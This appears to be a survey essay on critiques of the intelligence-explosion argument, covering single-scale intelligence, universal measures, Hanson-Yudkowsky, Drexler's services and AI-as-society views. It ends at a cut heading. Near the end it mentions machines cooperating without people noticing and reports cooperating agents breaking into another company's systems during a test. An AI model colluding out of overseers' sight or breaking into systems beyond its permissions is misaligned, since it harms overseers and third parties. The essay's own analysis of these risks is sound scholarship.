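According to Thorstad, the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and engineers can push only so much power through a chip before it overheats. Such limits mean that any explosion must end somewhere. Walsh sees no reason to think that humans are close to the limit of intelligence, or that the limit is far above us. Yampolskiy replies that the limit may be too far away to matter. Chalmers's argument requires only that intelligence can rise as far as AI++, and he considered a lack of motivation the more likely obstacle.

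Mathematics sets limits too. No program can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, and faster computers won't change that. Other problems can be solved, but the work quickly becomes too much as they grow. If each extra item doubles the work, a computer a million times as fast can handle only about twenty more items in the same time. Yampolskiy answers that a superintelligence does not have to solve impossible problems, and that there are plenty of solvable ones at every level of difficulty. Walsh himself notes that many of these results concern the worst case, and that AI often succeeds with methods that are good enough in practice. Some tasks will stay out of reach for all machines, but machines could still be far better than humans at the rest.

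Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, treats prediction as an essential part of intelligence and asks how a machine could get better at it by changing only itself. It could calculate more accurately until its calculations were perfect, and faster until it reached the limit of its hardware. It could also change its prior, the assumptions it starts from before it sees any data, but without data it would have no basis for choosing a better one. To keep improving, it would need more hardware or better data from the outside world.

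Suppose a coin is equally likely to be biased towards heads or tails, and lands on its favoured side 60 per cent of the time. After six heads and four tails, the probability that it is biased towards heads is about 69 per cent. A superintelligence that knew only these facts would arrive at the same figure as a competent student, and would have to toss the coin again to be more certain.

The example is unusually simple. People rarely learn all they could from their data, and two scientists with the same measurements may differ greatly in what they discover. A machine might therefore improve a long way before it ran out of things to learn from existing data. Benthall's limit applies to a machine that changes only its own program, but most defenders expect AI to also buy hardware and run experiments. He replies that if hardware and data become harder to acquire as the machine improves, recalcitrance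 will rise with intelligence. In his model, if recalcitrance and the machine's effort both rise in proportion to its intelligence, growth becomes linear.

Benthall calls this "not a decisive argument", since how easily a machine can get new data depends on its surroundings. A chess program can generate as many practice games as its computing time allows, because the rules determine who wins, but a program that designs drugs must wait for data on how they affect patients.

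## The case against a single scale, and what critics put in its place

The growth sceptics mostly do not dispute the single scale of minds, but other critics reject it. These critics argue that minds differ in kind, so many pairs of minds cannot be ranked by intelligence.

### The ladder in comparative psychology

Psychologists who study animals argued about a single scale of minds long before critics of superintelligence did. In 1958 Harry Harlow, known for his experiments on monkeys, wrote that animals' ability to solve increasingly difficult learning problems would roughly match their positions on "the phylogenetic scale".

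In the 1960s M. E. Bitterman looked for a single scale of minds using two kinds of problem. In one, an animal learned which of two options gave food, and the experimenter kept switching them. Rats got better at adjusting to the switches, but fish did not. In the other, one option gave food more often, for example 70 per cent of the time against 30. Rats tended to choose it every time, which wins 70 per cent of trials. Fish chose it about 70 per cent of the time, which wins only 58 per cent (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Bitterman gave each problem in a spatial and a visual form. Pigeons behaved like fish on one of these four versions, and turtles on two. He described the results as an ascent of the phyletic scale.

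William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell attacked this way of thinking in a 1969 paper, *Scala Naturae: Why There Is No Theory in Comparative Psychology*. According to Dewey's summary in an introductory psychology textbook, they argued that living species are not one another's ancestors, so arranging fish, turtles, pigeons and rats in a series cannot show how learning evolved.

The paper caused something of a crisis. Two years later, as Tolman (1989) recounts, another psychologist announced the "fall of comparative psychology". Greenberg, a psychologist at Wichita State University, defended a modified ladder made of levels of organisation, arguing that evolution tends to produce more complex animals. Rigato and Minelli (2013), in *The great chain of being is still here*, found biologists still using the old vocabulary of "lower" and "higher" species in papers that 16 leading journals published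 between 2005 and 2010.

Hodos and Campbell showed that the ladder is not a line of descent, but animals can still be ranked, just as cousins can be ranked by height. On Bitterman's four tests, the rat dominates the pigeon, the pigeon the turtle and the turtle the fish, if we count the rat's way of responding as better. Whether that order would hold on forty tests, including some at which fish excel, depends on how abilities are distributed among animals, which we can't determine from the shape of the evolutionary tree.

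### From a line to a space

In his 1984 paper *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, the philosopher Aaron Sloman wanted to stop looking for one boundary between things with minds and things without, but he also rejected a smooth continuum. He expected many discontinuities, because a system either has a particular mechanism or lacks it. For example, if you delete half of the instructions that let a program store a plan and revise it later, the program usually stops working rather than planning half as well.

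Sloman later added, in *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*, that researchers need to study the "niches" that minds occupy, the sets of requirements that each kind of mind meets. A design can suit one niche and fail in another, so asking how good a mind is without naming a niche is like asking whether a fin is better than a wing. Other AI researchers took up the phrase "space of possible minds". Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, used it for the whole range of biological, extraterrestrial and artificial minds that could exist.

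Minds differ along many dimensions, and no single dimension ranks them overall. They can still be compared, because one mind can surpass another on any number of these dimensions.

### Does the argument need the line?

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to measuring intelligence on a single scale. He expected Bostrom to call the scale a simplifying assumption, but thought that the argument for a quick passage from human to superhuman intelligence was much weaker without it.

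Davis accepted that some related quantities such as processing speed and memory size are real, but said we do not know how they relate to intelligence. He also accepted that Einstein and the village idiot are close together compared with a man and a mouse. He denied that a machine must therefore cross the smaller gap faster, partly because we know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about the mental processes all people share. He then questioned whether greater intelligence brings correspondingly greater power. Bostrom had pointed to the great effects of a fairly small increase in brain size during human evolution, but Davis replied that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effects. He suggested that a superintelligence might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse, more intelligent but without a matching gain in power.

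The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) replied in February 2015 with *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. The reply quotes a note in which Bostrom says that one could represent a mind by a "cognitive ability profile" with many dimensions instead of a single number. Bostrom had also argued that learning a future AI has an IQ of 6,455 would tell us almost nothing, since the AI might have special tricks for IQ questions and not much else. MIRI answered the point about the elephant by saying that differences between mammals are a poor guide to machines, which could in principle run a million times as fast as a brain.

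MIRI also defended the use of vague quantities, using the example of a Sumerian merchant who saw the first written records. He might have predicted that writing would make society's "knowledge level" rise faster and faster, and he would have been roughly right, although nobody could measure that level. The example is a fair defence of predicting a direction, but the merchant could not have said whether the change would take decades or millennia, and the dispute about an intelligence explosion is largely about speed.

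As the reply also shows, defenders who replace the single scale with a profile of abilities need evidence that the abilities they worry about will keep up with programming. MIRI considers it a central question whether gains in programming ability will bring gains in other abilities, such as strategy and persuasion, or whether those will "lag far behind". This question never comes up on a single scale, because a machine that moves up the scale improves at everything at once. Davis was therefore right that the single scale hides an assumption, though wrong if he thought the argument could not be stated without that scale.

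Kevin Kelly, a founder of the technology magazine *Wired*, brought the objection to a wider public in 2017 with *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his website, The Technium. He argued that if intelligence were a single dimension, we could rank animals as different as a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla, and that no scientific evidence supports such a ranking. A squirrel remembers where it buried thousands of acorns, which no human could do, but is dim in other ways. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, and that accelerating technology will produce many new kinds of mind, more like the Cambrian explosion of animal forms than a nuclear explosion.

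His main argument against a machine that beats us at everything comes from engineering: "You cannot optimize every dimension." A tool that does many jobs does each one worse than a specialised tool would. He added that, two centuries after the industrial revolution, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

Trade-offs of this kind apply when resources are fixed. A designer limited to the space in a squirrel's skull must choose between memory for acorns and something else, but one with ten times the space can have more of both. A general machine also only needs to outperform humans to dominate us, not specialised machines. It could do so partly by using specialised programs, as a mediocre chess player with a chess engine can beat the world champion. If a machine beat every human at every task anyone cared about, most people would understand what "smarter than humans"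 meant.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel developed the objection more carefully in 2026. They reject the familiar sequence in which AI advances from narrow systems to human-level general intelligence and then to superintelligence. They argue that "human-level" is a bad standard and that general intelligence may not be a single thing with levels.

The standard shifts, because people tend to stop counting an achievement as intelligence once a machine manages it, as happened with chess. The standard is also vague. Somebody could list all types of mental task, weight them, and combine a machine's scores into one number, with a penalty for serious incompetence at anything important. This scoring method, "Model X", might give 3.56, but there will always be a "Model Y" that is about as plausible and gives a very different number.

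They also call the standard "arguably unprincipled". Apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling, so it is unclear why humans rather than apes should be the benchmark. Humans learn language easily but read slowly, hold little in working memory and struggle with abstract logic. A measure built around this pattern favours whatever humans happen to be good at.

A general ability underlying performance in every domain would solve much of this, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that one exists. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes extremely complex processing, but it is not clear that it draws on the same ability as solving verbal puzzles. A measure must either give vision a weight or ignore a large part of human thought. IQ tests don't help, because their scores at best correlate with broader abilities in one species.

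Some critics define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and consider it more general when it covers a wider range of both. No finite being succeeds across all goals and environments. Human plans fail quickly in the deep sea or in interstellar space, and by a dolphin's standards humans could fall short because they can't communicate by echolocation.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who describes "savant systems" that far exceed humans in some respects and fall well short in others. Schneider warns that people who expect a machine that behaves just like a person to appear before superintelligence does could be caught off guard. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer not to rely on the word "savant", which is associated with stereotypes of autistic people, and instead distinguish familiar from strange intelligence. A mind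 is familiar to the extent that it resembles ours, either in its behavior or in the internal processes behind it. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, and an AI's is stranger than either, since it has no body to feed and shares no evolutionary history with us.

Image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures, can make strange mistakes. Researchers can alter a picture too slightly for people to notice and cause a classifier to confidently give it the wrong label. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the data that people cannot see, although some critics had concluded that such programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these failures to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that humans lack intelligence. In their view, neither a bizarre mistake nor an excellent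 score on one kind of test is enough to show whether an AI has general intelligence.

Their argument about weights works well against a number like 3.56, but not against every comparison. They accept that chess programs are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness", and when nearly all plausible metrics agree, it hardly matters that the choice among them is arbitrary.

They also expect humans to keep outperforming machines at some things for as long as the two have different architectures. That doesn't follow just from machines being strange. Mind C, with 95 for memory and 80 for planning, has a very different profile from mind A, with 90 and 20, but beats it at both. Similarly, a machine could make errors no person would make and still make fewer errors than people do at every kind of task.

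### A universal measure

If any list of human tasks is biased, one remedy is to count every possible task, as Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to do in *Universal Intelligence*. They started from the idea that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned it into a formula that applies to people, animals and machines.

An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses whether there will be zero, one or two heads, winning a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one every time, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice and change its guess.

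The measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

Υ (upsilon) is the agent's intelligence, and π is its policy, the rule that picks its next action from everything that has happened so far. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simpler environments get more weight, but every environment gets some.

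Even within one environment, somebody has to decide how much early rewards count relative to later ones. An agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 a round has 90 after 100 rounds. Another that spends 80 rounds exploring at 0.2, and then earns 1 a round, has only 36. After 1,000 rounds the explorer leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter did not want to choose a discount rate for future rewards, so they required each environment to limit the total reward it can give, which makes the preference for early or late rewards part of the environments.

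If the way of measuring complexity is fixed, ratios between Υ scores are meaningful, because an agent with twice the score can expect twice the weighted reward. The score cannot exceed 1. Hutter doubts that humans are already near that limit, but says he cannot rule it out.

Legg and Hutter justified the weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification. One reason to doubt it is that Occam's razor is about which explanation to believe, but the formula uses it to decide how much each task counts. Having a short description as a program doesn't make a task more important, unless agents are also more likely to meet such tasks.

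The larger difficulty is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. K is defined relative to a reference machine, a general-purpose computer that reads the programs. Suppose there are only two environments, a coin game and a maze. Reference machine 1 needs 2 bits to describe the game and 4 for the maze, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/16. Reference machine 2 needs 4 bits for the game and 2 for the maze.

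| Agent | Reward in coin game | Reward in maze | Υ, reference machine 1 | Υ, reference machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.156 | 0.250 |
| Q | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.169 | 0.113 |

Q is more intelligent on machine 1, and P on machine 2. This is the same problem as with memory and planning, except that the weights now come from program lengths instead of being picked by hand. Changing the machine can alter K by only a limited number of bits, because a program for one machine can begin with a translator for the other. But if the limit is 100 bits, the weight of an environment can change by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰.

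Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how much harm a bad choice of reference machine can do. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI gets the highest possible score on the measure, but no real computer could run it exactly. Leike and Hutter chose a reference machine that gives a large weight to one peculiar world. In that world, everything goes on as usual as long as the agent follows a particular policy, however foolish. If the agent ever departs from that policy, it gets zero reward from then on.

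AIXI with these weights will almost always stick to the foolish policy, because departing from it appears to lose too much expected reward. It can then score arbitrarily close to the bottom of the scale under the ordinary weights. The foolish policy itself comes arbitrarily close to the top if the peculiar weights are used for scoring instead. Although Hutter helped invent this measure of intelligence, he and Leike therefore call it "entirely subjective".

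A defender could reply that such reference machines are contrived and that we should use a natural one. That would help, but researchers haven't agreed on what makes a reference machine natural, and Leike and Hutter thought no answer was in sight.

They also proved that if we count all computable environments, no policy dominates any other. Consider an agent that always presses the left button. In a possible world that rewards only pressing left, no agent can do better, and one that explores the other buttons does worse. So even to claim that a machine is better than humans at everything, we have to specify which tasks matter. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence includes this restriction in the words "domains of interest".

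### What could replace the scale

The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo has proposed measuring minds by a profile of abilities, most fully in his book *The Measure of All Minds* (2017). Each ability has its own scale, based on the difficulty of the tasks that require it. If a system solves nearly all navigation problems up to difficulty 6, half of those at 7 and few above that, its navigation ability is about 7. The same system might score 3 for understanding what other agents want. He would like to define difficulty by the amount of computation needed to find a solution, so that the scales do not depend on how well humans perform on the tasks.

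A profile has no overall total, but a machine can still outscore humans on every scale. The profile also shows where a machine falls short. People still choose the scales, and someone who splits social understanding into ten abilities gives the machine ten chances to fail instead of one.

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, proposed in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than by the skills it has. Roughly, a system gets more credit the further a task is from what it already knows, and less credit the more built-in knowledge and practice it needed. If two programs reach the same standard at a new game, one after playing it 100 times and the other after 10 million, the first is far more intelligent by this measure. A third program whose designers wrote the winning strategy into it gets almost no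 credit.

Chollet tied his measure to a chosen range of tasks and did not claim that it was universal. For comparisons with people, he proposed tasks that rely only on basic knowledge nearly all humans share, such as that objects persist. Chilson and Schwitzgebel see accumulated skill and flexible learning as two more abilities that nobody can weigh against each other without being arbitrary.

A machine could outscore humans on Chollet's measure by learning every skill from less experience than we need. But a machine with a low score could still be powerful. If it needed 10 million examples to learn what a person learns from ten, but could get through them overnight, it might outperform us at nearly everything. It would be at a disadvantage mainly where examples are scarce or slow to collect, as in a war or an epidemic of a new disease.

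Other proposals don't require one machine to do everything. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler described "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of specialised systems, each superhuman at a limited task. Some of these systems develop new services as people need them, so the collection can adapt even if each one is narrow. The relevant measure is the range of tasks the collection covers and how well it performs each one.

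The services might dominate humans collectively, although, as Kelly expected, no single one would. Kelly similarly conceded that machines as a class already outdo any individual person at physical work, although no one machine does. The services could also speed up AI research together without any of them rewriting its own code. Drexler thought people would find such a collection easier to control than a single superintelligent agent because the services need not share a goal, though it would also give great power to whoever directed it.

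## The case that intelligence belongs to societies

Some critics of the intelligence explosion think human achievement already works like Drexler's services, with many narrow contributors who do far more together than any of them could alone. No individual knows how to make a computer from raw materials, and people can make one only because they trade and build on earlier discoveries. On this view, a scale of individual minds measures the wrong thing, and forecasts about one machine moving up that scale have the same flaw.

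### Hanson's thousands of small insights

Robin Hanson made this argument long before language models existed. In *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson (1999) listed a "local singularity" among several dreams of a future in which part of the economy hardly depends on the rest. He replied that the worldwide division of labour had made humans rich and that they were unlikely to give it up soon.

Hanson returned to the subject in a 2008 exchange of blog posts with Yudkowsky, which MIRI later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" is slang for a very fast intelligence explosion.) He imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools help its staff make better tools. It keeps its main improvements secret until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

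The closest real case Hanson knew of was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But these tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving its tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

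Yudkowsky thought Engelbart failed because better tools did not change their designers' brains, so too little of his output fed back into further improvement.

Hanson disagreed about locality, meaning whether one project could leave all the others behind, but he did not deny that AI might grow quickly. He distinguished a system's architecture, its most important and least modular features, from its content, the many small parts that developers can add or exchange. If most gains come from content that developers share, the whole AI industry might grow very fast without any project getting far ahead. Even twenty architectural insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by only about a million (2²⁰), which Hanson considered nowhere near enough for one project to take over the world.

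Suppose 100 teams each find a 1 per cent improvement every month. If they share everything, each team's system improves by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, every month, while a team that works in isolation gains only 1 per cent. A team that copies what the others publish but keeps its own discoveries secret is only about 13 per cent ahead of them after a year.

This changes if one team has a much better researcher. Hanson restated his position in *Debating Yudkowsky*, a 2011 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, and a reader replied that the first machine to surpass the best human AI researcher might produce insights ten or a hundred times as fast. If the secretive team's machine finds 100 improvements a month, the team will be 2.7 times ahead of the others after one month and about 20 times after three. So a leader can pull away even when every insight is small, if it finds enough of them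 itself. Hanson's conclusion therefore depends on how quickly rivals learn the leader's secrets. He expected leaks and shared standards to limit any lead.

The history of AI since 2008 supports each man on some points. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture, and he had hopes for Cyc, a project in which people entered common-sense facts by hand. Developers have since got much further than Cyc did by feeding huge amounts of text into neural networks. But Hanson also said that an AI would have to inherit "big chunks of the vast human content heritage", and that text is a large part of it. Yudkowsky doubted that AIs with different designs could trade what they had learned, because they would in effect think in different languages. Developers now routinely adapt one trained network to new tasks, and they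 can sometimes merge two versions of a network by averaging the numbers inside them.

In 2019 Hanson told the research group AI Impacts that examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his view. The transformer, the network design behind most of today's language models, is a good candidate. One team at Google introduced it in 2017, and it improved performance a great deal. But the team published the design, and competitors used it to build rival systems. The transformer therefore supports Yudkowsky's view that architecture matters greatly, but also Hanson's doubt that one project would get far ahead of the others.

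### Civilisation and services

François Chollet went further than Hanson in a 2017 essay, arguing that most of our ability to solve problems lies outside our brains, in language, tools, books and institutions. In an interview for the AI Podcast, he said that the idea of an intelligence explosion relies on an unstated definition of intelligence as something a brain has apart from its surroundings.

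Mind Matters (2018) quotes his argument that the intelligence of one human over one lifetime "cannot design intelligence", because otherwise one of the billions of people who have lived would already have done it. If it takes a civilisation to build AI, a machine slightly more intelligent than a person would be only one more contributor to a project that already has many.

But billions of people lived before 1903, and none of them built a working powered aeroplane. Then two brothers did, with knowledge and engines that earlier generations lacked. The first machine able to improve AI would likewise inherit everything people had published about AI, and its owner could run many copies of it. The argument from past lifetimes is therefore invalid. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky set out to test whether Chollet's arguments were valid, without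 trying to prove that an explosion will occur.

Chollet's better argument was that civilisation is already a self-improving system and has not exploded. Scientists make instruments that help them make better instruments, yet Chollet thought the result was only "measurably linear progress in our problem-solving abilities". Crivello quotes this passage in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* and answers that progress has already been exponential. Both descriptions fit some of the evidence. World economic output has grown roughly exponentially since the industrial revolution, while life expectancy in the longest-lived countries rose steadily by about two and a half years per decade from 1840 to 2000. Without an agreed measure of problem-solving, neither man can show that he is right. Civilisation has also had to rely on human researchers, whose numbers grow slowly, so its record is a poor guide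 to what would happen if companies could copy researchers.

A machine may also depend less than a person does on the knowledge a civilisation has accumulated. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, became better than any human at the board game Go after a few days of playing against itself, without studying any human games. Yudkowsky took this as evidence against Hanson, who had expected the need for accumulated human knowledge to be a barrier to sudden gains. But a program can generate its own data by playing games such as Go and chess, which it cannot do in drug design.

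Drexler's services would take over AI research piece by piece. Building an AI system involves separate tasks, such as collecting data, designing a network, training it and testing the result, and developers can automate each with a different tool. One tool might design a better network for another tool to train, and the improved network might then help with data collection. The technology as a whole would improve recursively, so the growth claim could be true without the single ascending mind that Good and Yudkowsky described.

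Since 2019 AI companies have moved only partly in this direction. They have automated many research tasks separately, but much of this work uses a few general models that can also act as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. Drexler allowed for agents as one possible service. But thousands of copies of one general model are less varied than the collection of services he described, and they all share any dangerous flaw in that model.

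### Language models as social technology

In 2025 the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans argued in *Science* that a large language model is better understood as a cultural and social technology than as an intelligent agent. They compared it with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all help people use information that others have gathered. A market price for wheat condenses what millions of buyers and sellers know about its supply, though each knows only a small part. A language model condenses what millions of people have written. On this view, asking whether a model is more intelligent than a person is a little like asking whether a library is.

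This is a good account of where a model's abilities come from, but it explains less about what the model can do with them. People also get most of their knowledge from others, and then act on it. A language model working as an agent may be able to look up how to break into a computer and then do it, which a library cannot. The comparison with a library therefore fits a model that answers questions much better than one that carries out tasks.

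In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as people who lived before farming, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that a more intelligent machine need not be more powerful if people keep control of what it can do. Their newsletter describes AI as "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence".

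However, if humans became powerful through knowledge and tools, a machine could become powerful the same way, without being much more intelligent than we are. It would need access to laboratories, money or computer networks, and companies have commercial reasons to grant it. Whether machines gain power then depends partly on whether people can withdraw that access when something goes wrong.

### Societies inside a machine

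Other critics accept the idea of an intelligence explosion but expect it to happen in a society rather than a single mind. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that each earlier explosion of intelligence, including the growth of human culture, created a new social unit instead of improving individual brains. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept a grain store's accounts without understanding how these affected the wider economy. They expect the next explosion to resemble the growth of a city, with billions of people working alongside a far larger number of AI agents. They think governments that prepare for one giant mind may be trying to prevent something that will never exist.

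They also claim that a society already exists inside today's reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their working before they answer. Their evidence is *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026). Evans worked on both papers and on the *Science* article, so the three are not independent.

Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary language models. Another language model then counted features of conversation in their working: questions followed by answers, changes of perspective, conflicts between perspectives and attempts to reconcile them. After adjusting for length, the researchers found that DeepSeek-R1's working was 34 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart's to contain questions and answers,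 and 21 points more likely to contain a change of perspective.

The judge also divided the working among imagined speakers with different personalities and expertise. In one chemistry problem it found five, including a sceptic who kept rechecking assumptions. To test the judge, Kim and colleagues gave it transcripts of human debates without the speakers' names. It matched words to the right speaker 82 per cent of the time when there were two speakers and 69 per cent when there were four. The judge can therefore separate real speakers fairly well. The test does not show that a model's working contains separate speakers, because there is no true answer to check the judge's divisions against.

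To test whether reasoning models benefit from sounding conversational, Kim and colleagues altered the internal activity of a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They used a program that breaks this activity down into 32,768 recurring features, and chose one that tends to appear with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" The model then attempted 1,024 arithmetic puzzles, in which it had to combine given numbers to reach a target. Strengthening the feature raised the model's accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, while pushing it the other way lowered accuracy to 23.8 per cent.

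This is good evidence that the feature affects accuracy, but weaker evidence that conversation does. Strengthening a random conversational feature raised accuracy only about 4 percentage points more than strengthening a random non-conversational one. Surprise may instead help because a reasoner who writes "Oh!" is likely to recheck its earlier work. The altered model checked its results almost six more times per puzzle. In a statistical analysis, Kim and colleagues attribute less than a quarter of the gain to checking and similar habits, but this doesn't establish that conversation produced the rest.

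In another experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a small model on the same kind of puzzle, rewarding it for correct answers and proper formatting. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58 per cent over 250 rounds of training. It also began to ask itself questions and to set one approach against another, though the reward did not favour this. Attempts to reconcile the approaches hardly increased. The model had already learned from human writing, including many arguments and conversations, so the experiment may have strengthened an existing habit rather than created a new one.

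Before this training, the researchers also showed some models examples of dialogue and others examples of a single voice solving the same problems. After 40 rounds, the models that had seen dialogue solved about 38 per cent of the puzzles and the others 28 per cent. With a different small model, the gap was wider, at 40 per cent to 18 per cent after 150 rounds. These comparisons support the value of dialogue more directly than the "Oh!" experiment does. But the models were tiny by current standards, and one that had seen no examples eventually caught up with the one trained on dialogue.

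The experiments therefore support the claim that a reasoning model can do better at some problems when its working resembles an argument between people. Evans and colleagues make the stronger claim that this conversational structure "causally accounts for" the models' advantage on hard problems. But the causal tests used small models, mainly on arithmetic puzzles, and the evidence for large models is only statistical. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the working is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of such a discussion.

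Neither interpretation gives much support to a claim about whole societies. Hanson's argument is about people who know different things, own different property and discover what works by trading with one another. The voices in a model's reasoning come from one network trained on the same data, and they gain nothing by winning the argument. The results may even help the case for a single superintelligence, because if one machine can hold a useful debate with itself, it can have some of the advantages of a society without depending on anyone else.

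### A society of machines

Even if intelligence belongs to societies, a society of machines could surpass humanity without any single machine being exceptionally intelligent. Machines could be better suited than people to forming what Bostrom calls a collective superintelligence, because a company could copy them quickly and give every copy a new skill at once.

Hanson accepted much of this. He wrote in 2011 that superintelligences will exist, and that their abilities will come mainly from vast content and computing power. He thought the economy would take several years to reach the very fast growth he forecast, whereas Yudkowsky thought one AI might take over the world in weeks. Several years would give people much more time to intervene, but the change Hanson forecast would still be drastic.

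Evans and colleagues expect eight billion humans to share their society with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions. With one trillion agents, humans would make up less than 1 per cent of that society. Evans and colleagues say humans will remain involved, but a minority that small would depend on institutions to protect its interests.

They propose to model such institutions on courts, markets and constitutional government. A court works because the roles of judge, lawyer and jury have clear rules, whoever fills them. Similarly, a labour department might use its own AI to check whether a company's hiring system discriminates. Hanson relied on property rights and liability. He suggested that AI developers should have to show, perhaps by buying insurance, that they could pay for any harm their creations caused. He preferred a future of simulated human brains, and expected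 that the simulated people would not exterminate humans, mainly because doing so would threaten the institutions that kept the peace among the simulated people.

Yudkowsky objected that human institutions rely on more than self-interest. People keep agreements partly because evolution gave them a sense of honour and a loyalty to their group's morals, and a machine might have neither. Institutions could still restrain such machines if the machines stood to lose more than they gained by breaking the rules. But machines that could cooperate without people noticing might avoid those losses. Having many agents does not guarantee safety, as became clear in July 2026, when hundreds of cooperating OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during a test.

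## The values built into the picture

Calling someone intelligent usually praises them as well as describing them. Philosophers use the term "thick concepts" for concepts that both describe and judge, such as bravery and cruelty. Anyone who defines or measures a thick concept has to decide what deserves the praise or blame. Cave applies this idea to the debate about superintelligence. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) applies it to definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.

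### What the texts assume

In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and three co-authors wrote in a newspaper article that "everything that civilization has to offer is a product of human intelligence". They thought AI might therefore help to end disease and poverty. An open letter signed by about 8,000 people repeated the claim. Cave replies that people in the eighteenth century valued industriousness and frugality most, and that even Galton thought achievement required zeal and hard work as well as ability. The psychologist Ian Deary lists creativity, wisdom, leadership and altruism among the things that intelligence tests do not measure. Hawking's sentence is true only if "intelligence" covers all of these qualities, and a machine that excels at science need not have them.

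In 1965, Good cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world. He wrote that an ultraintelligent machine was "by definition" worth far more, and suggested a million times as much, or one "megakeynes". He added that the machine might instead do that much harm. But his definition of such a machine covers only intellectual activities, so it cannot establish what the machine is worth.

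Another common assumption is that the more intelligent will rule. Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip us and take control. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) summarises the modern version as the idea that entities more intelligent than humans are hard to control. People can predict this outcome without approving of it. Human societies offer only weak evidence for the prediction, since their most intelligent members rarely govern them.

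Many writers also define intelligence as efficiency at pursuing any goal. Legg and Hutter do this. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of Hawking's co-authors, calls an entity intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve what it wants. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this the instrumentality thesis. It implies that choosing good goals is not part of intelligence.

A further assumption is that intelligence belongs to competing individuals. Most AI tests score one model working alone, and OpenAI's charter defines AGI by its ability to "outperform humans". Bostrom, by contrast, also attributes intelligence to firms, academic communities and humanity as a whole.

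Moravec assumed machine successors would be progress. In *Mind Children* he described them as our children and expected humans to fade away like aged parents. He thought "very little need be lost", because the machines could remember almost everything about us. An essay for the Social Science Research Council compares such stories with religious ones in which upheaval comes before paradise. Moravec's judgement depends on valuing memory and ability above the people who have them. Yudkowsky, most others who warn about superintelligence, and anyone else who wants people to go on living would say that nearly everything had been lost.

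### Intelligence as a right to rule

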